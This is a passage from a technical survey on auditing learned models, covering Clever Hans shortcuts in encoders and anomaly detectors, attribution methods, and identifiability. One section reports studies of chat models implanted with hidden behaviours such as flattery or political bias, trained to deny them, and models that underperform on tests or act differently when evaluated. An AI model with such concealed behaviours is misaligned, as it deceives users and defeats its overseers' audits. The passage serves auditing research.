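All these tests need a reference to compare the model against. The Myhill–Nerode metrics require an automaton that determines which continuations are legal, the inductive bias probe requires a list of which inputs share a state, and WorldTest requires a simulator that can produce the right answers. We have such references for games and street maps, but we mostly lack them for proteins and ordinary text, where it would be most interesting to find out what a model has learned.

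A failed test also rejects only the rules that the analyst proposed. The same orbit predictions can come from ellipses or from forces, so an orbit model that fails a test for forces may still have learned ellipses. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for methods that construct a model's implicit rules automatically. One such method is to learn an automaton from queries, but for large models the automaton may be too big to read.

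An analyst can run part of the compression test without a full set of rules, using only pairs of inputs that should be equivalent. These pairs can often be written by hand. For example, "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is shorter than Ann" should allow the same conclusions. Vafa and colleagues (2024) did something similar with puzzles about three people in three seats. They gave chat models two sets of clues that left the same seating plans possible, then asked whether a further statement was consistent with each set. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the seating, but its compression precision was only 0.21. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 (110B), reached 0.53. All eight are now long out of date, but the test can still be used on newer chat models because it needs only ordinary text replies.

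The analyst needs pairs that should lead to different answers as well as equivalent pairs, because a model that answered "consistent" to everything would pass a test made only of equivalent pairs. Each differing pair needs a question that reveals the difference. As in Connect-4, the shortest such question may concern a point many steps ahead, and finding it without knowing the rules is largely guesswork.

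## Right outputs for the wrong reasons, and the access needed to find them

The taxi models usually gave legal directions, but some had no reliable map. An image model can likewise judge correctly that two X-rays are similar, but only because both have text printed on them. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the unintended gestures of the people around it. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the effect while the irrelevant cue keeps appearing with the right answer.

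Most earlier work on the Clever Hans effect concerned supervised models. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for it in encoders and anomaly detectors. An encoder with this fault can cause problems in the many different systems that developers build on its representations.

### Text printed on X-rays

The first experiment imitated the early COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of infected patients were available. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise COVID-19 from the representations of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. All the positive X-rays came from a GitHub collection with many contributors. About 94% of the negative training images came from a single hospital's archive, published by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

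The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative images, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly. On the GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it reported COVID-19 in 40% of the healthy cases.

Even the 88.6% is less impressive than it looks. The test set had 70 positive images, all from GitHub, and 70 negative ones, 45 of them from the NIH. A rule that ignored the lungs and called every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would get all the positives and 45 of the negatives right, for a balanced accuracy of 82.1%.

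To see what PubMedCLIP was responding to, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, which divides the similarity of two images among pairs of their parts. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, much of the similarity came from text printed on both. Heat maps of the classifier's decisions also highlighted printed markings. In the NIH images, markings in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19. The healthy GitHub images had different markings, which may be why the classifier so often misclassified them.

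This account is plausible, but the experiment did not include retesting the classifier with the text removed. The two collections differ in their hospitals and dates, so the gap in accuracy shows that the source matters but doesn't establish that the text is the reason. The 40% also represents 10 of only 25 images, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%.

*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary by the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, traces the reliance on text to CLIP itself and calls such widely used models a "single point of failure".

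### Logos on trucks and people with fish

The evidence about text is stronger for the original CLIP, because Kauffmann and colleagues changed the images. BiLRP had shown that CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the lower left corner. The team trained a classifier on CLIP's representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then added a similar logo to all 400 test photographs. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. In 43 of the 78 errors on the altered photographs, the classifier now labelled another kind of truck as a garbage truck.

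In photographs of certain fish, BiLRP highlighted the person holding the fish. CLIP's similarity scores depended on the face, while those of SimCLR and the related method Barlow Twins depended more on the body. The test here measured accuracy on photographs with people, reweighted so that common species did not dominate. The table gives accuracy in percent. The supervised model has the same architecture but learned from labels.

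| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logos | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The logo result is clear, since only CLIP's accuracy fell by more than a point. The fish result is less clear because SimCLR did just as badly on fish without people, so the presence of people can't be the whole reason for its drop. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse when people were present.

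The types of error are better evidence. On the photographs with people, over 70% of the errors for SimCLR and Barlow Twins were predictions of one of the six species most often photographed with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised model. A person in the picture therefore seems to have made these classifiers more likely to predict those species.

### A defect detector that depended on noise

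The next experiment used photographs of manufactured products. D2Neighbors, a simple anomaly detector, compares a new photograph $x$ with stored photographs $u_j$ of flawless products:

$$o(x)=\operatorname{softmin}_j\ \lVert x-u_j\rVert^2 .$$

The soft minimum gives most weight to the nearest stored photographs. Kauffmann and colleagues kept the five of 15 product types on which this detector worked well. Its average F1 score on them was 0.92. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found, and 1 is perfect.

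Heat maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but a noticeable part of the anomaly score came from the background. A further analysis divided the score by frequency, separating coarse patterns from fine detail. Much of the background's contribution came from the finest detail, such as wood grain or specks on a pill.

If the detector depended on fine detail, removing that detail should affect its results. The original procedure shrank each photograph by keeping some pixels and discarding the ones between them, which leaves a grainy picture. Switching to a method that smooths neighbouring pixels together improved the picture quality, but it raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26% and lowered the F1 score to 0.80.

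Suppose, for example, that noise gives every photograph a score of 10 and a defect adds 5. A threshold of 12 catches every defect. If smoother pictures halve the contribution of the noise, a defective product scores $5+5=10$ and passes inspection. Lowering the threshold to 7 would catch it again, so a factory might repair some of the damage by recalibrating. But missed defects do not set off alarms, so the factory might not notice that anything is wrong.

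PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network, also got worse, from 0.92 to 0.85. Its largest drop was on toothbrushes, from 0.89 to 0.64. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that its feature extractor responds strongly to the regular pattern of bristles, so it no longer detects very thin bent bristles after smoothing.

### The 2020 forerunner

Several of the same researchers had studied this problem earlier. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, compared three detectors: a density model, an autoencoder and a deep network that measures distance in a learned feature space. For photographs in which people had marked the defective pixels, they computed

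$$\text{Clever Hans score}=\text{detection accuracy}-\text{explanation accuracy}.$$

Detection accuracy is the AUROC, and explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heat map and the marked pixels. On toothbrushes, the deep network had a detection accuracy of 96.4 out of 100 and a Clever Hans score of 76.0, so the similarity between its heat maps and the marked defects was only about 20. One bottle had a large contamination at its centre, but the autoencoder's score came mainly from fine details near the rim.

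For the density model, the study derives the cause mathematically. In images with thousands of pixels, a new picture tends to be about equally far from every training picture. The score then behaves like the average squared distance to the training pictures, which equals the squared distance to their mean $\bar x$ plus a constant:

$$o(x)\approx\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2+\text{constant}.$$

The detector in effect compares each plank of wood with an average plank. Each plank's grain differs across the whole picture from that average, and this difference can outweigh a small hole.

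Because the three detectors had different weaknesses, Kauffmann and colleagues also put the detectors' scores on a common scale and averaged them. The combined detector found fewer anomalies than the deep network but had a lower Clever Hans score. Kauffmann and colleagues expected it to generalise better, but did not test it under new conditions.

The Clever Hans score counts every mismatch between the heat map and the marked pixels against the detector. A detector that responds only to the edge of a stain would score badly, even though the edge is a good reason to raise an alarm. The heat map may also be inaccurate. The resizing test in the later study is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a heat map.

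### Why the researchers blame the training method

In supervised learning, a Clever Hans effect usually starts with a coincidence in the data, such as a watermark that appears on most pictures of horses. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that in unsupervised learning the effect comes less from the data than from the model and its objective.

SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise two crops of the same photograph as related. If a photograph shows a person with a fish and the person is in the middle, most crops contain part of the person, and matching the person is enough to solve the task. The objective does not reward the model for also representing the fish. CLIP learns to match photographs with captions, and printed words and faces often help with that. Training on more photographs of the same kind would not make these shortcuts less useful.

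The distance-based detectors give the clearest evidence, because the data stay the same and only the formula changes. Suppose 1,000 background pixels each differ from the stored picture by 0.1 and 10 defective pixels each differ by 1. If the detector adds up the absolute differences, the background contributes 100 and the defect 10. With squared differences, both contribute 10. With fourth powers, the background contributes only 0.1 and the defect still contributes 10. Better resizing lowered the F1 score by 0.19 with absolute differences, 0.12 with squared differences and 0.08 with fourth powers, so the score fell more when the formula gave the background more weight.

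The argument is less conclusive for encoders. CLIP learned from pictures and captions collected from the internet, so its strong representation of text could come from those data as well as from the objective. An encoder that represents text strongly gives a classifier a shortcut, but the classifiers could use logos and people only because these happened to appear more often with some labels than with others in the labelled photographs.

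The study describes the effect as widespread but provides little evidence of how common it is. It examined a handful of models on selected classes, and it used product types on which D2Neighbors already did well.

### Repairing the encoder and the detectors

Kauffmann and colleagues tried to remove the faults from the unsupervised models, since otherwise every system built on them would need its own repair. They found which channels in an early layer of CLIP responded most to text and switched them off. With five channels off, accuracy on the trucks was 85.2% without the logos and 85.0% with them. Switching off 20 channels lowered both figures to 81.2%, presumably because some of those channels also carried useful information.

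For the anomaly detectors, the repair was to blur every picture slightly, both in training and in use. The table gives F1 scores.

| Detector | Old resizing | Better resizing | Old resizing, with blur | Better resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
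| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The repairs also support the diagnoses. Removing the channels that respond to text fixed CLIP's errors, which suggests that text caused them. But each repair targets one known cue. Blurring would be a poor choice for a product whose real defects are fine scratches, and removing the text channels does not stop a model from relying on the people in fish photographs.

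A customer with only query access could not do either repair properly. The first changes CLIP's internals, and the second requires rebuilding the detector from blurred pictures, since blurring only the new pictures would make them differ from the stored ones.

### Which steps needed the model's internals

BiLRP and the heat maps rely on relevance propagation, which needs the model's weights and activations. The tests that followed needed only inputs, outputs, and some information about the images.

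| Suspected cue | What suggested it | How the study tested it | Needed for the test besides queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on X-rays | BiLRP | Accuracy for each source | Labels and sources |
| Logos on trucks | BiLRP | Adding a logo to every picture | Labels |
| People with fish | BiLRP | Accuracy on pictures with people | Labels and a person detector |
| Fine noise | Relevance by frequency | Changing the resizing method | Labels |

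Internal access therefore helped to identify suspect cues, and queries helped to confirm them. Kauffmann and colleagues emphasise that BiLRP needed no labels and no record of where each X-ray came from. They also plotted the representations in two dimensions and coloured them by source or by the presence of a logo. Such plots can show that a cue is prominent, but only if someone has already thought of the cue and coloured the points by it.

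A person still had to look at the BiLRP results and recognise that the highlighted text was irrelevant. This is easy with a logo but would be much harder with a faint shadow that might or might not be a symptom.

### Whether masking could have found the same flaws

The study did not include a search by queries alone, so we can only judge from how the methods work. Queries could probably have found the text and the logos, because these occupy a small area and hiding them in both pictures should lower the similarity. FIxLIP's match between the word "doll" and a printed "dollar" shows that masking can reveal CLIP's sensitivity to text. People holding fish would be at least as easy to find, since they cover a larger area.

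Masks might miss some of what BiLRP revealed. A small marking may share a patch with part of the lung, and a grey square over an X-ray can change the representation for reasons unrelated to the text. Relevance propagation leaves the picture intact. Kauffmann and colleagues point out in the 2020 study that it is also much faster for anomaly detectors, because it needs a single pass and no sample of the input data.

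The noise, however, covers the whole picture, so hiding one region at a time would at best show that the background contributes to the score, not that the fine grain is responsible. An analyst can instead remove frequencies, which is as easy as removing a patch. The study's frequency charts have 19 bands, so removing them from a photograph one at a time would take only 19 queries besides the original, and would show how the anomaly score depends on each band.

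Someone has to think of trying frequencies, but this was also true of the analysis with internal access, where the researchers added the division into frequencies themselves. D2Neighbors works only with pixels, so examining its internals would not have given them the idea.

### What training examples and weights add

Looking at training examples is another way to find an irrelevant cue. Crabbé and van der Schaar adapted two kinds of method for ranking training examples by their importance to a representation. The two kinds need very different access to the model.

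The first kind asks how the model would change without a particular example. Suppose a model stores only the average of its training numbers, 1, 2 and 9. The average is 4, so the squared error for a new input of 2 is also 4. Without the 9, the average would be 1.5 and the error 0.25, so the 9 was harmful for this input. Retraining a large model once for every example is impractical. Influence functions instead estimate the change in the loss $L$ for an input $x$ when training example $x^n$ is removed:

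$$\delta^nL(x)\approx\frac1N\big\langle\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta),\,H_\theta^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(x^n,\theta)\big\rangle .$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $H_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. For a model with a million weights, this matrix has a trillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. A positive result means the example helped. The calculation requires the weights, gradients and training data. A related method, TracIn, also needs copies of the model saved during training.

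An autoencoder's loss also depends on the decoder, which the developer may have discarded, so Crabbé and van der Schaar keep only the gradients for the encoder's weights. They see no obvious way to extend the method to contrastive encoders such as SimCLR, whose loss is defined for pairs of inputs.

The second kind of method only compares representations. The simplest version lists the training examples whose vectors are nearest to that of the new input. SimplEx instead looks for weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 and rebuild the new vector from the training vectors. For example, if the training vectors are $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the vector $(1,0.5)$ gets the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. These methods need the training examples and the encoder's outputs for them, but not the encoder's own weights or gradients, and they also work for contrastive encoders.

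Crabbé and van der Schaar tested both kinds of method by measuring how often the most important training examples had the same label as the new input. These examples shared the label much more often than the least important ones did, and the comparison-based methods usually did better than the influence-based ones. The test suits comparison-based methods because examples the encoder treats as similar, by giving them nearby vectors, often show the same kind of object, whether or not they shaped the encoder. For instance, if two identical training images are the nearest neighbours of the new input, both will rank at the top, even though removing one may hardly change the model.

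The same method was also used to compare encoders trained on handwritten digits for different tasks. The example scores of three autoencoders had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.12 with each other, and 0.06 to 0.07 with those of a classifier. If every neighbour counted equally, a correlation of 0.1 would mean two encoders shared roughly one neighbour in ten. So encoders that highlight fairly similar pixels may still group the images quite differently.

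Checking nearest neighbours might well have exposed the X-ray problem. In the plots by Kauffmann and colleagues, PubMedCLIP's representations grouped more by source than by disease, and healthy GitHub images overlapped with infected ones. An analyst who looked up the neighbours of a misclassified image could have noticed that they came from the same collection, and perhaps that they had similar text. Someone with a record of the sources could find the gap without the neighbours, by comparing the accuracy for each source.

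### Auditors with and without internal access

A more direct way to find out what internals add is to have an auditor examine the same models with and without access to their internals. Researchers have recently done this with clinical networks trained on labelled outcomes and with chat models given further training to implant hidden behaviours, but not with models straight from unsupervised training.

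In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated stroke patients. Each network had at most one artificial relationship planted in it. In one network, for example, the risk rose once an invented laboratory value exceeded 6. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that could run calculations, audited the networks. Its tool contained the network's weights in one condition and only returned predictions in the other.

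The two conditions gave almost identical results. On the largest networks, with 38,401 weights, the auditor found the planted relationship in all six runs with the weights and in all six without them. In both conditions, it wrote simplified formulas that explained 96% to 98% of the variation in the network's predictions. The auditor did much worse when it could see the weights but could not calculate, finding one kind of relationship in only one of three runs on networks with 3,457 weights.

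In a second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, Liu and Yang (2026) used data from 19,435 real stroke patients. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor, and mixed them with eight clean models. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs from queries alone. They also gave it the weights of two clean neural networks, which raised the accuracy of its formulas only from 0.947 to 0.951, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

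The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures described something present in the model but small. About 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find. The planted flaw was first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but runs on clean models usually listed problems too, so a user with an unknown model would still have to check the first item.

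These conditions favoured queries. The models had about 20 or 25 named inputs and returned an exact risk, and the auditor could request unlimited predictions within its time limit. The prompt in the stroke study also listed the three kinds of problem to look for, and a script written to check for them found all 24 flaws. It is far from clear that this result carries over to an image encoder, which has over 100,000 inputs and unnamed outputs.

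Language models are a harder test because the possible inputs are practically unlimited. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and others (2025) asked four human teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward, and three discovered it. It also cites a study by Taylor and others in which query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

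Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the investigation many times. They gave each of 56 versions of a chat model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained the models not to admit to them. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

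| Additional tool | Access | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5 |
| Varied texts for the model to continue | Queries | 58.0 |
| Varied prompts for writing the user's next message | Queries | 53.2 |
| Varied opening words for the model's reply | Queries | 51.6 |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Internals | 22.3 |

The three best query tools each outperformed all five tools that used model internals. Steering towards honesty was counterproductive because the models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

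The comparison favoured the queries in one respect, so it doesn't show that internals are useless. In the three best query tools, a second language model generated a wide range of prompts. Without that help, the same techniques succeeded in only about 35% of runs, no better than ordinary chat. Internal tools might also improve with similar help. The best query techniques also require control over the exact text that the model continues, which a commercial chat service may not allow.

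The results also depended heavily on how the developers implanted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents describing it, and letting them continue a text revealed it in over 80% of runs. Internal tools also helped with some of these models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. All the behaviours came from narrow additional training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops during ordinary training.

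Queries can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Sheshadri and colleagues cite recent experiments in which language models showed awareness of being evaluated.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) did find an advantage for internal access. It tested for bias by changing a concept directly in a language model's activations instead of rewriting the input. This often indicated substantial bias where the usual comparison of inputs and outputs showed little. The researchers then confirmed the bias by changing the inputs in a different way, so queries could also detect it, although the first set had missed it.

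## What inputs and outputs cannot determine

An audit can miss a flaw because nobody tried the input that would have revealed it. Further queries reduce this risk. An audit can also miss a flaw in how a model computes its outputs, because two models can return the same output for every possible input but compute it differently, and no number of queries can distinguish them.

### Machines that agree on every test so far

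In 1956, Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a finite machine by feeding it symbols and recording the symbols it returns. He proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment, other machines would have given the same results, although a further experiment could distinguish them from the original. Fields (2012), in *Bell’s Theorem from Moore’s Theorem*, explains that the proof works because the rules an experimenter infers may be all the rules of a small machine or some of the rules of a larger one.

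The three-state automaton from the section on Angluin's algorithm accepts a string if the number of 1s is divisible by 3. An analyst who tested all 2,097,151 strings of up to 20 symbols could not distinguish it from a second automaton that also counts the symbols, gives the same answers for those strings, and accepts every longer one. The second automaton needs at most 61 states. The two disagree on a 1 followed by twenty 0s, so testing all strings of 21 symbols would distinguish them, but it would not rule out an automaton that first differs at 22 symbols.

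Experiments can therefore prove the minimum number of states a machine has, but never the maximum. Fields points out that people can still build a model of the machine and make predictions with it, but finite observations cannot prove that the model is complete.

Fields also restates the theorem to say that a finite set of observations cannot prove that all of them came from the same system. This matters to anyone who rents a model, because the provider might replace it between two queries. An analyst who sends the same 100 questions every morning will notice a replacement that answers any of them differently, but not one that differs only on other questions.

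Moore's theorem holds even if the experimenter has many identical copies of the machine. With a single copy, it may also be impossible to find out which state the machine started in. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes this as the main conclusion of later work on Moore's experiments. Suppose a machine starts in state P, Q or R, and its light is off in all three. Button A turns the light on only from P, and button B only from Q. After one press, the machine ignores both buttons. If the experimenter presses A and the light stays off, the machine started in Q or R, but pressing B can no longer show which. Pressing B on a second copy would. A new conversation with a chat model is usually equivalent to a new copy, because it starts afresh unless the product remembers earlier conversations.

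### What a limit on the number of states restores

If the analyst knows that the machine has at most $n$ states, its outputs on all strings of up to $2n-2$ symbols determine its outputs on every string, because any two such machines that agree on those shorter strings agree on all strings.

To see why, put the states of both machines together, which gives at most $2n$ states, and group them by their output. If there is only one group, both machines always return the same output. Otherwise there are at least two. Split any group whose members move to different groups on the same input symbol, and repeat. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will either. Every round before that adds at least one group, and $2n$ states can form at most $2n$ groups, so at most $2n-2$ rounds split a group.

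If the automaton that counts 1s is known to have at most three states, testing it on the 31 strings of up to four symbols is enough to identify it, because the limit rules out the impostor with its many extra states. A limit of ten states requires 524,287 strings, and each further state roughly quadruples the number. Choosing the strings cleverly often reduces the number needed, but not for the password automaton described earlier.

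For models with continuous inputs, a limit on how fast the output can change also lets an analyst draw conclusions about untested inputs. Suppose a detector reads one temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and its anomaly score cannot change by more than 2 per degree. If an analyst tests every whole degree, the score at any other temperature must be within 1 of the score at the nearest tested one. Without that limit, the tests could miss a jump in the score between 41 and 42 degrees. Even with the limit, testing every combination of whole-degree readings from ten such sensors would require about $10^{20}$ tests.

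A language model with a maximum input length has a finite number of possible inputs, but too many to test in practice. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ texts of ten tokens. In 2022, Goldwasser and others showed that, under standard assumptions, cryptographic constructions can hide a model's behaviour from any feasible set of queries.

### Different machines with identical behaviour

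Even if the analyst knows the output for every input, this may not determine how the machine works. In an example from Calude and colleagues, one machine has two states, each of which returns 0 and leads only to itself. Another machine has only one such state. Every experiment on either machine returns only zeros.

Calude and colleagues also describe two ten-state machines that can reproduce each other's outputs, although neither contains a copy of the other's transitions. But they prove that the smallest machine with a given behaviour is unique, apart from the names of its states. Someone who knew all the outputs could therefore work out the smallest machine that produces them, but not whether the actual machine is that small.

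In statistics, identifiability is the extent to which a model's observable behaviour determines its internal quantities. For next-token predictors, this extent is known unusually precisely.

### What next-token probabilities fix

As in the discussion of the softmax bottleneck, the model turns a text $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ and stores a vector $g(y)$ for every token $y$. The probabilities are

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{u}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(u)\big)} .$$

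The model's outputs depend on the text vector $f(x)$ and the token vector $g(y)$ only through their dot product. If $f(x)=(1,2)$ and $g(y)=(3,1)$, the product is $3+2=5$. Doubling the first coordinate of $f(x)$ and halving the second gives $(2,1)$. Doing the opposite to $g(y)$ gives $(1.5,2)$, and the product is still $3+2=5$. If we make the same change for every text and every token, we can't detect it by querying the model. More generally, we can multiply every $f(x)$ by any invertible matrix $A$, as long as we multiply every $g(y)$ by the inverse transpose of $A$.

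Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that for a large family of models, this is the only freedom left. Their result needs a diversity condition. For vectors with $m$ coordinates, the text vectors $f(x)$ must span all $m$ dimensions, and so must the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ between the token vectors and that of a fixed reference token $y_0$. If two models have vectors of the same size, one of them satisfies this condition, and they give the same probabilities for all texts and tokens, then

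$$f(x)=A f'(x)$$

for a single invertible matrix $A$ that works for every text.

The proof is short. Dividing two probabilities removes the sum in the denominator, so

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

Each token gives one linear equation for $f(x)$, and $m$ suitable tokens determine it. Suppose the log-ratios of two tokens for some text are 4 and -1. The text vector must then be $(4,-1)$ in a model whose token differences are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and $(2,-2)$ in a model whose differences are $(2,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$. For any other text, the second model's vector will also have half the first coordinate and twice the second.

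The condition requires more tokens than dimensions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider it easy to satisfy for GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The two models can have different architectures and any number of layers, because the result concerns only the last vector before the probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the result to earlier layers as an open problem.

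An outsider who can read all the log-probabilities can compute the log-ratios of $m$ suitable tokens, which are a version of the model's final representation. Any linear probe that works on the hidden vectors therefore has an equivalent that works on the outputs.

The outputs determine which texts a linear classifier can separate, but not which texts the model places close together in its final layer. A rotation preserves distances, but the matrix $A$ can also stretch the vectors, which can change a text's nearest neighbour. Suppose three texts have the vectors $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1.5)$. The second is closer to the first than the third is. Doubling the first coordinate and halving the second gives $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,0.75)$, and the third is now closer.

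### Information that never reaches the output

The diversity condition can fail. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens, whose vectors are $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. For a text vector $(f_1,f_2)$, the logits are $f_1$, $f_1+f_2$ and $f_1-f_2$. Since $f_1$ adds the same amount to all three, it cancels out of the next-token probabilities. A model could store the name of a text's author in $f_1$, where a probe with internal access could read it, but any change to $f_1$, even a nonlinear one, would leave the probabilities the same.

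Marconato and colleagues generalise the earlier result to cover such cases. They first remove the parts of the text and token vectors that do not contribute to the dot product. They then prove that two models give the same probabilities if and only if invertible linear maps connect the remaining parts and preserve the dot products. Unlike the earlier result, this one does not require the models' vectors to be the same size. The outputs also determine how many dimensions remain after the removal.

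They derive from this which linear properties equivalent models must share. One such property is the linear representation of a question appended to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model represents the question linearly if the relevant part of its vector after the question is a fixed linear function of its vector before the question, plus a constant. For example, the log-ratio of "yes" to "no" after the question might be $2f_1-f_2+1$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the vector's coordinates before the question. In an equivalent model with coordinates $f_1'=2f_1$ and $f_2'=f_2/2$, the same log-ratio is $f_1'-2f_2'+1$, which is still linear.

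If the property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect the outputs, then either all models with the same probabilities have it or none do. An analyst with full log-probabilities could test for it without looking inside the model. If the property held for every possible question and every next token, the model would have a low logit rank.

Equivalent models can differ in the parts of their vectors that don't affect the outputs. Researchers have often observed that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". If these differences are parallel within the part that affects the outputs, there is an observable consequence: after every text, the log-ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is proportional to that of "lucky" and "luckiest". Outside that part, the differences could point in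 any direction without changing any probability.

Yet the usual plots of the directions of greatest variation in the whole vectors often show parallel lines, which large distortions in the unused part would hide. Marconato and colleagues conclude that something beyond the outputs must make models without such distortions more likely. The diversity condition may hold for these models, or the architecture or training algorithm may rule out the distorted ones. The similarity between trained models is therefore partly an empirical fact about training that the theorem alone cannot explain.

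### Nearly equal probabilities

Two separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to being linearly related as models and datasets grew. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent representations depends on what "nearly equal" means.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of difference between two models' output distributions, and it is closely tied to the standard training objective. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small, although no linear map connects their representations. In each model, the inputs form clusters around a circle, one for each label, and each cluster points most closely towards its own label's vector. The second model arranges the clusters and their label vectors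 in a different order. Both models therefore choose the same most likely label for every input but disagree about which labels are next most likely.

Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more confident. They assign almost all the probability to the label they agree on and differ only on tiny probabilities. The table shows simulation results. The mean canonical correlation is 1 if the representations are linear functions of each other and close to 0 if they have no linear relation.

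| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence between two models can be small even when they disagree strongly about unlikely labels, because it weights each disagreement by the label's probability. Suppose one model gives a picture the probabilities 0.9999 for "dog", 0.000099 for "cat" and 0.000001 for "ship", and another model swaps the last two. The first model gives "cat" 99 times the probability of "ship", and the second does the reverse, but the KL divergence is only 0.00045.

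The same construction implies that, if each training input has only one correct label, two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have unrelated representations.

To see whether this happens in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations so they could plot them. In one model, the truck cluster lay between the car and ship clusters, while in another it lay between the car and horse clusters. The two models had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55.

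This shows that equally good models can arrange their inputs differently, but the two models' outputs were not nearly equal. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, higher than in any row of the table. Also, in two dimensions, each cluster on a circle has only two neighbours. With more dimensions, trucks could be close to cars, ships and horses at once.

### Distances that restore the guarantee

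The remedy is to compare logarithms of probabilities, so that a change from 0.000099 to 0.000001 counts as a large one. For each label $y$, Nielsen and colleagues take the log-ratio of $y$ to a reference label and compute its standard deviation $\psi(y;p)$ over the inputs. The main part of their distance between two models $p$ and $p'$ is the largest value, over nearly all labels, of

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p')}\right]} .$$

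The full definition also compares the reference label, repeats the calculation with inputs and labels exchanged, and adds small terms for differences in the standard deviations. In the simulation above, this distance stayed at about 1.32 in every row while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. Before comparing the representations, the method transforms each one using its own model's label vectors, so harmless linear changes do not affect the result. Because the dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.25 for two dimensions, or below about 0.00065 for 768. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to apply.

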